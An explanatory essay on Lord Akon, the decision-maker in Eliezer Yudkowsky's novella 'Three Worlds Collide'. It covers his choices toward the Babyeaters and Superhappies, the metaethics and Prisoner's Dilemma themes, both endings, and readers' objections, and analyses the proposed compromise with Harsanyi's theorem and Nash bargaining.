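# Lord Akon in Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Three Worlds Collide"

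## Who is Akon, and what situation does he face?

Lord Anamaferus Akon is the main decision-maker in *Three Worlds Collide*, a science-fiction novella that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and writer on rationality, published online in early 2009. Akon commands a human research ship, the Giant Science Vessel *Impossible Possible World*, which meets two alien species about a day apart. The first species eats most of its own children when they are old enough to talk and object. The second has removed all suffering from itself, feels the suffering of others as its own, and wants to remove it from everyone else, which it has the technology to do.

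Akon has to answer both alien species on humanity's behalf, with no time to consult Earth. He refuses to fire on the first and accepts the second's plan to change the values of all three species. Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, the acceptance stands, and in the other, the ship's guardian of sanity stops Akon from keeping his word.

### Publication and purpose

The novella came out in eight daily parts from 30 January 2009, beginning with *The Baby-Eating Aliens*. It ran on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human rationality that, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, started in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its principal contributors. Long fiction was an odd fit there. One reader asked whether it would do better on a separate sister site, and Yudkowsky answered that the sister site, LessWrong, wasn't ready yet, and that people were asking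 him now what sort of values aliens might have. LessWrong launched that February, seeded with his old posts, and, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, opened posting on 5 March. It now hosts all eight parts. The science-fiction novelist Peter Watts recommended the story in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* (2009) before the last part appeared.

The question about aliens had a recent cause. On 29 January Yudkowsky had argued on the blog that human value has many components, and that a future missing just one of them might be worth nothing. Some readers replied that any species shaped by evolution would probably end up with values much like ours. Yudkowsky thought this was true only in part. He rated it likely that an evolved alien species would have something like pleasure and pain, less likely that it would get bored the way humans do, and unlikely that it would have a sense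 of humour. (The second species in the story has intense pleasures and no jokes.)

Yudkowsky writes in his introduction to *Three Worlds Collide* that the story is meant to illustrate "some points on naturalistic metaethics", along with other issues of rational conduct. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true, rather than of which acts are right. A naturalistic metaethics explains this without gods or moral facts that exist independently of the physical world. In Yudkowsky's version, the truth of a moral claim ultimately depends on what human minds care about. He wrote in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, an essay of 9 February 2009, that the ground level of morality lies in our preferences over particular, concrete situations, and that moral abstractions rest on those preferences. He argued that if people did not hurt when they saw someone else hurting,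 they would be asking a different question from "what should we do?", rather than answering that question wrongly.

In the story, a crew member puts the same view to Akon. The child-eating aliens look for the baby-eating thing to do, the pain-free aliens look for the thing that makes everyone super happy, and neither is looking for the *right* thing to do, whatever word the translation software picks. So the aliens' disagreement is not by itself evidence that humanity has gone wrong. This view differs from the kind of relativism that holds each species is right by its own standards. When a human says it is wrong to eat a child who wants to live, "wrong" keeps its human meaning, and the claim is true no matter who eats the child, though nothing guarantees that the aliens will care.

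*(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* reports that Hanson objected to making moral arguments through fiction, saying that a good writer can shift people's moral beliefs through the choice and order of the dilemmas. He said he would rather read academics making explicit arguments. Yudkowsky replied that he had set out the explicit arguments first, and had worked hard to present the pain-free aliens' case as favorably as possible. Hanson has a point about order, at least, because a reader of this story condemns the child-eaters before meeting a species that condemns humans on much the same grounds.

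### The Administrator and his ship

The story takes place some centuries from now. AI and molecular nanotechnology never worked, and biotechnology only partly did, though well enough that people live for hundreds of years. Humanity reached the stars through starlines, wormholes that each connect two stars. More than a billion starlines lead away from the Sun, and most colonies are a single jump from Earth. The ship *Impossible Possible World* sets out from one of these colonies, Huygens, a system of fifteen billion people. A starline vanishes if either of its stars is gone, and nobody aboard the ship knows of any other way to close one.

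The ship is investigating a starline that flared up without warning. At the far end the crew finds the debris of a nova, which occurred when a dwarf star siphoned hydrogen off its companion until its own surface briefly ignited. Two alien ships also arrive there. Some readers commenting on *Three Worlds Decide*, the fifth part, found this suspicious and guessed that a hidden superior being was staging the encounter. Someone replied that the nova worked as a rendezvous signal. Opening a starline is expensive, so two species will rarely run into each other directly. They are much more likely to have a neighbouring star in common, and when such a star flares, every starline connected to it flares too, and everyone comes to look.

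Akon chairs the ship's Command Conference, a group of specialists that includes the Lord Pilot, the Lady Sensory (who runs the ship's instruments), the Lord Programmer, the Ship's Engineer and a Master of Fandom, whose expertise is fiction. A former psychologist has just become humanity's first Xenopsychologist. Akon is an Administrator, a leader trained to take everyone's advice, decide alone and answer for the result. He was an Administrator for a hundred years and has been a Lord Administrator for twenty. The title is rare because it takes about a century in one profession to earn, and most people get fed up and switch careers within fifty years.

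All hundred and twenty years of Akon's salary are held in escrow, where they earn him a steady income, but he loses all the money if he makes an indefensible mistake. This is meant to tie absolute power to absolute accountability. Akon would happily leave this decision to a committee or a majority vote, but in his world's experiments, no arrangement of non-Administrators has done as well as one Administrator weighing their advice. The ship's greater conference can still vote no confidence in him, and the Lord Pilot threatens to make it do so.

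Nothing in his career has prepared him for this. Until now nobody had seriously tested his authority, and he admits in private that he has gone along with society all his life without thinking its values through for himself. (His first words on hearing of aliens, which history will preserve, are "What? SHIT!")

Akon would normally rely on the ship's prediction markets, which guide most decisions aboard. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, so the price of a contract is a running estimate of the event's probability. After first contact, the markets become unreliable. The traders expect to lose nearly all the risk capital they hold back home, prices swing wildly, and the officer who interprets the markets reports that he has no idea what the prices mean.

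The Ship's Confessor is a master rationalist in a silver hood who guards the crew's sanity. He carries a small stunner, the only one anyone aboard may use, in case he judges that someone's mind has broken down. His order has sworn never to command and never to meddle in politics, but in practice he polices how the crew thinks. When the Lord Pilot calls for a crusade against the child-eaters, the Confessor orders him to sit down because he has not said what he would put in place of what he wants to destroy. The Confessor watches Akon too. Before opening one important transmission, the Lady Sensory glances at the Confessor, who nods to confirm that Akon is still sane.

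### The Babyeaters

The crew names the first species the Babyeaters. They are tall crystalline creatures whose technology is a little behind humanity's. They first send petabytes of their own archives and a short greeting. The greeting includes a sincere compliment, which the ship's translation program renders as "YOU HAVE NOT KICKED US / THEREFORE YOU EAT BABIES".

In *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, the Xenopsychologist reconstructs how such a morality could have evolved. The Babyeaters' ancestors spawned hundreds of offspring at a time, as many fish do. They began farming very early, when they were about as clever as chimpanzees, and raised all their young in communal pens. There was never enough food, but a parent who added more children to the pen still ended up with more survivors. The tribe did best if the adults killed most of the young and fed the rest properly.

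Biologists generally expect the individual's advantage to win that kind of contest, since a trait that helps a group of unrelated animals but harms its bearer tends to die out. Punishment can reverse the result. Babyeater tribes treated parents who hid a child, or were lenient with their own, the way human tribes treat traitors, so cheating was no longer an advantage. The emotions that enforced the cull came first, and honour, friendship and loyalty later evolved from the same circuitry. The Babyeater word for "good" means "to eat children", and their symbol for "wrong" is also their symbol for "mercy".

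When this account appeared, one reader objected that parents who fed only their own young would avoid the shared-pen problem, so tribes of such parents should outcompete the Babyeaters. Yudkowsky conceded that he had needed baby-eating aliens for the plot and had worked out the explanation afterwards, but he also cited a laboratory experiment in which selection between groups had produced cannibalism. The reader also thought that a very improbable species makes a poor warning about alien values. That seems fair, but Akon's predicament only requires that such a species be possible.

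"Babies" is a mistranslation, because the victims are closer to preteens and have full-sized brains. They play and try out ideas, they haven't yet developed the adult emotions that would make them approve of the cull, and they run from their parents when it comes. About one in a hundred survives. The Engineer works out that the children who are eaten stay conscious inside the parent for about a month, without a body or senses and probably in great pain, because a Babyeater's brain is hard crystal that resists digestion much better than its body does. By the Lord Pilot's count, the Babyeaters kill ten times their adult population this way every year. They could have engineered themselves to bear one child at a time, but chose not to.

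The Babyeaters are also peaceful, scientific and honest, which makes them hard to deal with. They have fought no wars since the last of them took up the scientific method, though those who used it had first killed all those who didn't. When they realise that humans do not eat their young, they send a long, carefully composed argument that humans should start, on the grounds that heavier culling would speed up human evolution. The Lord Pilot wonders why, in that case, they have never bred thousands of children per couple rather than hundreds. The Xenopsychologist replies that evolution was never their reason, since they were eating babies millions of years before they had heard of it. She would not want the crew to convince them that eating babies is wrong, because they have no concept of forgiveness and would hunt themselves to extinction.

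Akon thinks about this first encounter as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, yet both do better if both cooperate. With the usual illustrative numbers, and the humans' payoff first in each pair, it looks like this:

| | Babyeaters cooperate (hold fire) | Babyeaters defect (attack) |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate (hold fire)** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans defect (attack)** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

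If the Babyeaters hold fire, the humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the Babyeaters attack, the humans get 1 by attacking back and 0 otherwise. Attacking scores higher either way, and the same is true for the Babyeaters, so if both sides reason like this, each gets 1 when it could have had 3. From the first minutes, Akon hopes that no species could reach the stars without understanding this. The Confessor tells him that he assumes too much. Once the crew learns about the children, they see the 5 in the bottom row as a rescue rather than a selfish gain.

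### The Superhappies

The third ship belongs to a species that introduces itself, through its own translator, as the Maximum Fun-Fun Ultra Super Happy People. The Superhappies use a single chemical system for both genes and thoughts, whereas humans use DNA for one and nerve signals for the other. When they have sex, they exchange thoughts directly. The Xenopsychologist suspects that this has been their only way of communicating since before they were intelligent, and that they can also pass on knowledge and skills this way. Their first spokesman cries when he learns that humans can't do this, because he takes it to mean that there is no love anywhere among the stars.

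Once they had the technology, the Superhappies eliminated bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among themselves. They kept their empathy, a general ability to feel whatever others feel, and never adjusted it to exclude pain because they did not expect to meet a starfaring species that still felt any. News of the Babyeater children therefore incapacitates almost their entire crew. Command passes to the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu and her two sisters, whose tradition is to suppress emotion in an emergency so they can help more. The Lady 3rd negotiates with Akon from then on.

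She objects to humans as well. She tells Akon that human adults may have theories about why pain is worth keeping, but human children do not share them; a child in pain only wants it to stop. The crew had just made a similar point about Babyeater children, who never agreed to their parents' philosophy, and Akon sees the parallel at once. He later wonders why human doctors only partially numb the area when a ten-year-old is screaming over a broken finger.

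Her proposed compromise is to combine the utility functions of the three species. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent values more. The agent then picks the action that leads to the highest number, or the highest on average when it is unsure what will happen. Combining the three functions means changing what each species wants, and she can make that change to humans whether or not they consent.

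The crew's rough estimates all suggest that the Superhappies are more capable than humans. From the delays in the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu's replies, the Lord Programmer reckons that Superhappies think fifteen to thirty times as fast as humans, and he estimates that their technology is about two hundred years ahead. The Xenopsychologist suspects that they have been in space for only about twenty years. Their ship feeds on the nova debris and grows by 2% an hour, fast enough to split in two every thirty-five hours. When the Lady 3rd first asks whether humankind will put an end to its own suffering, the Lord Pilot looks at the Engineer, who shakes his head. The humans have no weapon that would work on her ship, and their shields would hardly slow it down.

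## What does Akon decide, and why?

Akon's first decision is to leave his ship's deflectors off. He makes it within minutes of seeing the Babyeater ship, before his crew can read its messages. The *Impossible Possible World* survives in the nova debris only because its shields absorb the radiation. They run on a self-sustaining reaction that an enemy could stop with a directed beam, which would burn the crew at once. The Lord Pilot wants to put up deflectors to block such a beam. Akon has him prepare them without switching them on, and asks the Lady Sensory whether the aliens have raised theirs. They haven't. In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, Akon takes this as a gesture of goodwill, because it leaves the aliens open to attack, and he decides to return it.

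The Lord Pilot points out that the aliens' reaction is about ten times weaker than the humans', so no shield of theirs would hold anyway. The aliens lose nothing by leaving their shield down, and they tempt the humans to do the same. Akon answers that the aliens could have attacked before the humans knew they were there, but spoke instead. The Pilot suspects that they want information first, and that they sent their enormous archive to make the humans feel they owe something in return. They leave the point unsettled because the Lord Programmer then gets his translator working.

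Akon first replies with a short, apologetic message. He asks for several alternative translations of it, if possible, so that the aliens can tell a machine produced them. Then he calls for volunteers to pick out human texts and holograms that give away none of the engineering behind recent technology. But the material still reveals that humans don't eat their children. A day later, when everyone understands what that could mean to a Babyeater, he takes full responsibility for sending it. The Babyeaters also pass the texts on to the third ship, which lets the Superhappies greet the humans in English, an effect Akon didn't foresee.

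### Refusing to fire

By the second day the crew knows about the children, and the Pilot again demands that the deflectors be raised. Akon still wants them down. He reasons that even if the Babyeaters killed everyone aboard and followed the starline back to Huygens, they could not wipe out a more advanced species, and that leaving the deflectors down preserves whatever chance of peace there is.

The Lady Sensory asks whether Akon really wants peace with the Babyeaters. When the Master of Fandom starts to object that you can't impose human standards on aliens, she slaps him. She and the Pilot want to save the children, whatever it takes. The Pilot proposes destroying the Babyeater ship to keep the advantage of surprise, then going home and coming back with an army. The Master asks what happens when the rescued children grow up. The Pilot suggests altering their genes so that they bear one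 child at a time, but the Xenopsychologist thinks they would loathe themselves for being unable to eat babies, and that it would be kinder to kill them.

Akon refuses to fire because the Babyeaters did not fire, even after they knew that humans don't eat babies. He thinks they had more to fear than the humans do, because they know they can't defeat humanity and can guess what it could do to them. Their best chance was to destroy the one ship that had found them, then run and hope no others followed, but they didn't. The Xenopsychologist attributes this to something like honour, but much stronger than the human version. Akon doesn't accept that it is so much stronger. Both species have been at peace for centuries, and he won't end that peace by firing.

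The Pilot says that he will, once the greater conference has voted Akon out. If human society lets the killing go on, he will resign from it and invade with an army of his friends. Akon tries a dominating move he learned as a student, rising from his chair and leaning forward, but the Pilot stands up too and is four inches taller. Akon can't find anything to say. His refusal stands only because the Confessor, who has sworn never to command, stops the Pilot.

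### The "true" Prisoner's Dilemma

During this argument Akon remarks that he never understood the Prisoner's Dilemma until that day. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* explains the idea behind the remark. He thought the usual picture of the game was fake, because a real Prisoner's Dilemma requires each player to prefer betraying a cooperative partner to cooperating with him, and most people don't feel that way about another human being. Someone with any impulse toward altruism, honour or fairness would rather both sides cooperated, whatever the money or the prison terms, and only wonders whether the partner feels the same. Telling people to pretend to be completely selfish doesn't fix this, because they can't really do it.

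In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, you don't care what your opponent wins. In Yudkowsky's example, humans face an agent that cares only about making paperclips. Both sides need the same substance, which the humans would use to cure a fatal disease afflicting billions of people. If the agent cooperates, the humans can save an extra billion lives by defecting, while the agent loses only two paperclips, so defecting looks like a duty. But the payoffs are ordered as in the standard dilemma, so fewer people live if both sides defect than if both cooperate. One reader, commenting on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, offered the Spanish conquest of Mesoamerica as a real case. Some natives are said to have asked whether the Spaniards ate gold, because they couldn't see why anyone would kill for a shiny decoration.

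The Babyeaters are a harder case than paperclips because what they stand to gain is worse than worthless to the crew. A Babyeater civilisation left in peace goes on eating its children, so it seems right to defect even if the Babyeaters cooperate. Akon insists that the rest of the logic is unchanged, because if both sides reason like this, both defect and there is war. The LessWrong user MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] War and/or Peace (2/8)* reposted a wiki summary that describes the whole episode as the true Prisoner's Dilemma against aliens.

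A reader commenting on *The Super Happy People (3/8)* reached Akon's position through different reasoning. The reader argued that if humans may forcibly remake a weaker species for the sake of human values, a stronger species with different values may do the same to humans, and asked how humans would want that species to treat them. The question comes up almost at once in the story. When the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu asks Akon why he hasn't disabled the Babyeater ship, he says that it didn't disable his. She concludes that humans are "symmetrists", and a moment later she appeals to that symmetry when she asks humankind to stop suffering, because human suffering causes her species pain.

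### The talk with the Confessor

Akon argues that she too must think pain is sometimes better than pleasure, because she hurts when others hurt and would presumably feel less like the person she wants to be if she didn't. She replies that this pain is only a by-product of her species' general empathy. If her people met a species they could not repair, they would replace the shared pain with an urge to help. When Akon protests that humans chose to keep their pain, she tells him that this choice matters less under her values than under his.

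Akon withdraws to his private quarters with the Confessor. He is tired but doesn't dare take caffeine in case it reorders his priorities. He asks whether humanity went down the wrong path. The Confessor has often wondered the same thing, since history had so many branchings that humans can hardly have got them all right. But he tells Akon that meeting the aliens is no reason to worry more than before, because neither alien species is asking the human question about what is right. Two people who add up the same column of figures and get different totals each have a reason to check their work, but the aliens are adding up different columns from humans.

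Akon's teachers made him study metaethics at sixteen so that he would never let a god or some basic moral fact override his own scruples. This training doesn't help much when he thinks of the Lady 3rd and of a child screaming over a broken finger. The Confessor reminds him that human brains generate an error signal whenever something human-shaped disagrees with them, then asks whether he would prefer a life with no pain or sorrow, and sex all day long. When Akon answers, "Not... really," the Confessor shrugs, says that Akon has judged, and asks what else there is.

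That seems too quick, because Akon admits he has never thought the matter through. If morality rests on what people care about, it matters whether he would still care about keeping pain after thinking hard about it, and his answer to one question while tired doesn't settle that.

Later in the conversation, the Confessor draws back his hood and turns out to be about five hundred years old, one of the very few people left who were born before star travel. On the old Earth he was a violent thief who sold hard drugs. He says that humanity nearly took the Superhappies' path, and that in a sense he tried to take it himself, though he wasn't a very competent neuroengineer. He also reveals that his generation nearly overthrew the government when their children legalised rape. Akon finds the old law quaint and can't imagine what harm they expected. So the human values Akon is trying to protect have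 already changed in ways that horrified earlier generations. The Confessor concludes that people his age remember too much disaster to guide humanity, and that Akon has to make the decision.

Akon is certain that humanity would have rescued the Babyeater children even if the Superhappies had never turned up. The Confessor disagrees. He expects that people would have been outraged for a while, considered what a rescue would take, and got used to the children's deaths. He also thinks the Superhappies will save the children no matter what humans do, and that so many of them are dying in such pain that rescuing them could outweigh even the extermination of humanity. Akon thanks him for the reminder that you can't always get everything you want.

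### Accepting the compromise

The crew's best suggestion is an alliance in which the Superhappies supply the technology to invade the Babyeaters and alter their children. Akon sees that the Superhappies could then treat humans the same way. They don't need human labour or capital, so the humans have little to bargain with. He therefore opens a channel and asks the Lady 3rd what she thinks she can do with the other two species. She would have liked to hear his ideas first, but she describes the compromise, under which humans would lose bodily pain and start eating infants that are not yet conscious. Akon nods, but when she asks whether that means yes, he says it only means that he has heard her.

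Akon privately thinks the Superhappies' proposal may be the best general procedure for a meeting between alien species. When the Lord Pilot rejects it outright, Akon points out that the Superhappies have offered humans more than humans were going to offer the Babyeaters, whom nobody had thought of compensating.

The Ship's Engineer then reports a way out. He has compared the Babyeaters' scientific archive with humanity's, and their value for one physical constant is ten billion times larger. The constant measures how strongly the forces behind starlines interact with the force that holds atomic nuclei together. He tested the Babyeaters' figure on the ship's drive and found it correct. This means that any ship with a medium-sized drive can make a star go supernova, and that human physicists must have faked the published value to hide this. The Engineer had wanted to tell only Akon, but he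 let slip that there was a secret, so Akon made him tell the whole Command Conference. The others now know enough to act without Akon.

The Pilot proposes to wait until the Superhappies have gone and then blow up the main star of the nova system. Every starline that meets there would vanish. The crew would die, but the Superhappies could no longer reach humanity. The officers are nodding when Akon points out that nobody could reach the Babyeaters either, and they would go on eating their children indefinitely. He asks whether the human race is worth that. He admits that the Superhappies will turn humans into something less than human, though not all that much less. He says there will still be art, stories and love, and that he has gone entire hours without pain and didn't find it so bad.

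Before anyone can answer, the Lady 3rd calls for a decision. Akon warns her that he can't speak for all humankind and that others may decide differently. She asks whether he is an unusual human decision-maker. He says not particularly, and she infers that other human leaders would choose as he does.

Akon's last argument returns to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Blowing up stars is easy, so a species that couldn't cooperate would have destroyed its own star before anyone met it. The Babyeaters and the Superhappies both have the weapon and have avoided destroying themselves. Humanity survived by hiding the weapon from itself, which makes it something of an impostor among them. He thinks the Superhappies have cooperated as fairly as they could, and that humanity can only do the same. He tells the Lady 3rd that he is personally inclined to accept.

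She then asks whether humans and Babyeaters are allied, since the Babyeater ship saw the humans first and didn't fire. Akon, caught off guard, says no. The Confessor shouts a warning too late, and her ship destroys the Babyeater vessel, which Akon had faced down the Pilot to protect. She explains that her negotiations with the Babyeaters failed, as she had predicted, and that she had promised them nothing. She says that destroying the ship will make it easier to sweep through their starlines, and that more children would die during any delay. Akon wants to protest, but he can see that this will save lives. When she asks whether he will warn the Babyeaters, he sincerely answers no.

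The Superhappies leave to deal with the Babyeaters first, which they expect will take several weeks. Akon orders his ship home. The Lord Pilot screams and lunges forward, and behind someone's back the Confessor takes out his stunner. The two endings differ in whom he stuns.

### The Normal Ending

In the first ending of *Three Worlds Collide*, the Confessor stuns the Pilot and Akon's promise holds. Some weeks later, Akon stands on a hotel balcony on Earth, under guard because many people want to attack him, and watches the Superhappy ships arrive. The Superhappies have already begun to keep their side of the bargain. Their ships, which used to look revolting to humans, are now made of shifting, iridescent crystal that both humans and Babyeaters would find beautiful.

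A quarter of Akon's crew killed themselves when they learned the terms. He thinks the share on Earth is probably larger, but the government won't publish figures. Many parents have also killed their children. The government tried to stop them but had little to threaten them with, because they were going to die anyway. Nobody has told the Superhappies, who would have intervened, and people carry the bodies out in plain boxes in case the aliens are watching from above.

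Akon also fears becoming someone who isn't quite him, but he can't understand the suicides, because death changes every part of a person into nothing. A tendril from one of the ships stops at his balcony, and he steps into the capsule at its end. On the way up he pinches his arm, very hard, to feel pain one last time, and begins to cry. He then lives "happily ever after."

### The True Ending

In the second ending, which became the true one through a challenge Yudkowsky set his readers, the Confessor stuns Akon and starts giving orders. The Master of Fandom objects that Akon did not seem insane. The Confessor agrees, but says Akon was too honest to break his promise to the Superhappies, and he could not let Akon keep it. He believes he has betrayed his calling three times, and takes off his hood.

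The Pilot's plan was to destroy the star at the nova, which would have cut all three species off from one another. The Confessor has Huygens in mind instead. Destroying it would cut off only the humans, so the Superhappies could still reach the Babyeater children. Akon's objection to the Pilot's plan therefore doesn't apply, but fifteen billion people live at Huygens.

When the ship arrives there, the crew post a contract on the local prediction markets and back it with nearly everything they own. They are betting that the starline to Earth will become impassable in three hours and forty-one minutes, and that everyone still in the system will die within half an hour of that. In an attached note, they urge anyone with a starship to fill it with children and go. Trading on an unpublished discovery is illegal, but a contract with the right emergency signatures spreads almost as fast as the signal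 itself. Every married trader drops what they are doing and tries to get their children to a starport.

The president of the Huygens clearing house demands an explanation. The Lord Pilot, now in Akon's chair, tells her that the aliens let the ship go because the crew arranged for them to hear a plausible lie. The lie was Akon's acceptance, which he had meant. She works out that the crew intend to blow up her sun. She says not even a tenth of the planet's children can get out in the time allowed, but eight hours would be enough to evacuate everyone. Her own Confessor argues that any extra chance of the aliens arriving first puts the whole species at risk. The president replies that nobody knows how closely the aliens are following or has ever tested the weapon. She demands nine hours and threatens to destroy the ship if she doesn't get them, and her Confessor stuns her.

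The story treats this second stunning as lawful because nobody could call her thinking sane. But her doubts about the weapon and the aliens were reasonable, and the crew had no answer to them.

The ship uses its drive to steer forces inside the star into a feedback loop. The forces make fusion easier, and more fusion produces more of the forces. Evacuation ships are still disappearing down the starline to Earth when it starts to fail. The crew have a few seconds to add something to their final report, and the Lord Pilot shouts, "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

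## Is the compromise fair, and was Akon right to accept it?

The Lady 3rd Kiritsugu's plan would change what all three species want, including her own. She calls it the obvious starting point for further negotiation, but Akon accepts it without making a counter-offer.

### The terms

| | Gives up | Takes on |
|---|---|---|
| **Babyeaters** | Eating sentient children; bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | A new life cycle, in which children become self-aware only after the cull |
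| **Humans** | Bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Bearing extra infants and eating most of them shortly before they become sentient |
| **Superhappies** | Some of their simpler pleasures | The same practice of eating infants; humour, art that humans enjoy, and more complex pleasures |

The Babyeaters' cull would look much as it did before. Their young could still run, scream and make simple spoken objections, but they would not be conscious and so could not suffer. The Superhappies would change themselves only if their total pleasure did not fall significantly, and they would learn to joke but not to lie. They also want humans to accept "untranslatable 2", their translator's label for a gift that the Lady 3rd expects to strengthen what humans call love. Her people would benefit too, because they very much want to have sex with humans, and the gift would make this possible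 with mechanical aids.

The compensation for all this is unusual because most of it consists of changes to other species. The Lady 3rd assumes that humans care what kinds of civilisation exist, and so value a Superhappy civilisation with jokes and art more than one without. By the same reasoning, the Babyeaters gain when two more species start eating babies.

Akon thinks the compromise is fair mainly because the humans had planned something worse for the Babyeaters, with no compensation. Besides altering the children, the crew had suggested sterilising the adults. If the adults could not be sterilised and would not surrender, humans would imprison them, and if prison cost too much, they would kill most of them and keep a few to pass on the culture. Being better than that plan does little to show that the compromise is fair. Akon also has the impression that the Superhappies would have offered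 the same terms from a weaker position. That would be a good test of fairness, but he has only seen them in the stronger position.

### Adding up three species

The Lady 3rd talks about combining utility functions as if this were a matter of arithmetic. An invented example shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose that each species scores two outcomes by its present values, and that someone adds up the scores:

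| | Humans | Babyeaters | Superhappies | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All left alone | 100 | 100 | 20 | 220 |
| The deal | 60 | 40 | 90 | 190 |
| All left alone, Superhappy units tripled | 100 | 100 | 60 | 260 |
| The deal, Superhappy units tripled | 60 | 40 | 270 | 370 |

Leaving everyone alone wins by 30 in the first two rows, and the deal wins by 110 in the last two, even though no preference has changed. Tripling every number in an agent's utility function changes neither how it ranks outcomes nor which gambles it would take between them, just as measuring a distance in feet instead of yards doesn't change the distance. The result therefore depends on how many human units a Superhappy unit is worth, which nobody knows.

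In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant, if each member maximises its expected utility, the group as a whole also maximises some expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. This is a good argument for adding utilities, but the theorem doesn't supply the weights, and the verdict on the deal depends on them. In the original units, humans lose 40 and Babyeaters lose 60, while the Superhappies gain 70. If humans and Babyeaters each have a weight of 1, the deal increases the weighted sum only if the Superhappies' weight is above 100/70, or about 1.43.

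The Lady 3rd never tells Akon what weights she is using. Counting each species once would reward a species for splitting up. One commenter on the fifth part of the story suggested that humans do this by blowing up Earth's star, so that the surviving pockets of humanity could each strike a separate compromise and pull the final mixture closer to human values. Another suggested wiping out the Babyeaters so that their values never entered the mixture. Weighting species by population has a similar problem. Yudkowsky told readers he had considered a conversation about populations and expansion rates but left it out, partly because a species could then commit itself to expanding faster.

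Harsanyi's theorem also takes everyone's preferences as given, whereas the compromise changes them. Converted humans might well score their new lives at 95, but judging the change by their new values would justify any alteration that makes people like the result. The Lady 3rd avoids this mistake, at least when she describes the compensation, which she says will make her civilisation more valuable by the current standards of humans and Babyeaters.

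In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a bargaining solution that avoids the problem of units. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if there is no deal. Among the deals that leave nobody worse off than that, the solution is the one with the largest product of gains. Tripling every number on the Superhappies' scale triples the product for every deal, so the ranking stays the same.

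The answer now depends on the disagreement point. If no deal means that everyone is left alone, humans lose 40 by accepting and Babyeaters lose 60, so Nash's rule excludes the compromise. If no deal means forced conversion, suppose that humans would score 50, Babyeaters 30 and Superhappies 80. Each species then gains 10 by accepting, and the product of their gains is 1,000.

The Lord Pilot compares the deal with humanity as it was the day before, while Akon compares it with what the Superhappies could do if he refused. Akon's comparison is the right one for deciding how to answer the Lady 3rd, but it can't show that her offer is fair, since a robbery isn't fair just because the mugger could have taken more.

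### Readers' objections to the bargain

The Babyeaters turned the deal down. One commenter argued that their refusal shows the deal isn't symmetric, since fair-minded Babyeaters would not have proposed it if they had been the stronger side. Another thought the Superhappies should at least have kept offering more until they found terms the Babyeaters would accept, even if the Superhappies then rejected those terms, because this would have given the two sides a range to negotiate within. In reply to a related complaint, Yudkowsky said that, from the Superhappies' standpoint, they had already made the cooperative offer, and the Babyeaters defected by refusing it. This explains the Superhappies' behaviour but assumes that the offer was fair, which is the point in dispute.

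The Babyeaters' reasons for refusing matter more than the refusal itself, because greedy people refuse fair offers too. In a later LessWrong discussion thread, *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide (5/8)*, a commenter pointed out that the Babyeaters love their children and want to feel pain when they eat them, because the pain is part of a noble sacrifice for the group. Eating a child who was never sentient would be much less of a sacrifice.

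Some readers thought the humans were also getting very little. One wrote that Superhappy art and jokes were worth basically nothing to either of the other species, while people care enormously about staying who they are. Another said that humans don't need the Superhappies to change, and proposed a smaller deal in which humans would give up bodily pain and the most severe anxiety and depression and accept untranslatable 2, while the Superhappies stayed as they were. Suppose this deal scored 75 for humans, 40 for Babyeaters and 85 for Superhappies. The gains over forced conversion would be 25, 10 and 5, with a product of 1,250, so the deal would rank above the Lady 3rd's plan under Nash's rule, even with the threat of force built into the baseline. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a deal can be better than forced conversion and still be a poor deal.

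Yudkowsky explains that the Superhappies don't share the human attachment to one's present personality or to individual choice. As far as they can tell, they are trading units of utility and offering humans a good deal. If so, they have left out much of what humans would lose. Other readers thought humans would lose less. One saw no harm in eating infants who had never been conscious, if people felt no disgust and nobody was hurt. Another would have accepted the compromise if removing pain did not damage the rest of the human mind.

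Several readers wanted Akon to force better terms by threatening to blow up the nova's star, which would have cut the Superhappies off from the Babyeater children, their first priority. In exchange for not doing it, humans could ask the Superhappies to help the children and leave humanity alone. One reader wanted an automatic detonator, so that the Superhappies could be sure the threat was real. In Nash's terms, such a threat makes disagreement worse for the other side, which generally gets a player a better deal.

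The threat looks much weaker in practice. Akon had one ship, no way to consult the rest of humanity, and an opponent that could destroy him at once. The Engineer wanted to wait until the Superhappies had gone before using the weapon, in case they noticed. Destroying a star the size of Huygens takes nearly four hours, and if the star at the nova takes even roughly as long, the Superhappies would have had plenty of time to stop Akon. He would also have been threatening to let the Babyeater children go on dying, which horrified his own officers. Threatening to destroy Huygens instead would have spared the children but put the people living there at risk.

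One commenter asked why anyone thought Akon could refuse, arguing that if the humans had said no with nothing else to offer, they would have died at once and the Superhappies would have carried out the plan anyway. The story doesn't establish that the Superhappies would have fired, but it strongly suggests that they would have imposed the changes, and the Xenopsychologist says so when the Pilot rejects the offer. This is a good defence of Akon's decision to accept, but it undercuts his belief that he owes the Superhappies his cooperation. If he couldn't refuse, his acceptance was closer to a surrender than an agreement, and people don't usually think a promise made under threat binds the person who made it, let alone the rest of the species.

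Even if Akon could not refuse, he could have asked for changes, since the Lady 3rd had invited further negotiation. One reader suggested that humans could have pain switched off by default and turn it on if they chose. This would have met her complaint about children. It would not have removed all the adult pain that her people share, but they were prepared to alter their own empathy for a species they could not repair, and Akon never asks why they can't do that for humans.

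The commenter who opened the discussion in *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide (5/8)* listed five things that Akon could have tried, and others tested them:

- **Asking for untranslatable 2 first.** If humans could feel their children's pain, the two sides might understand each other before bargaining. The reply was that the Superhappies want to end suffering, and would not want to start by spreading it to more people.
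- **Giving it to the Babyeaters.** Adults who felt what their children felt might stop eating them. But the Babyeaters already value the pain of the sacrifice and regard mercy as evil.
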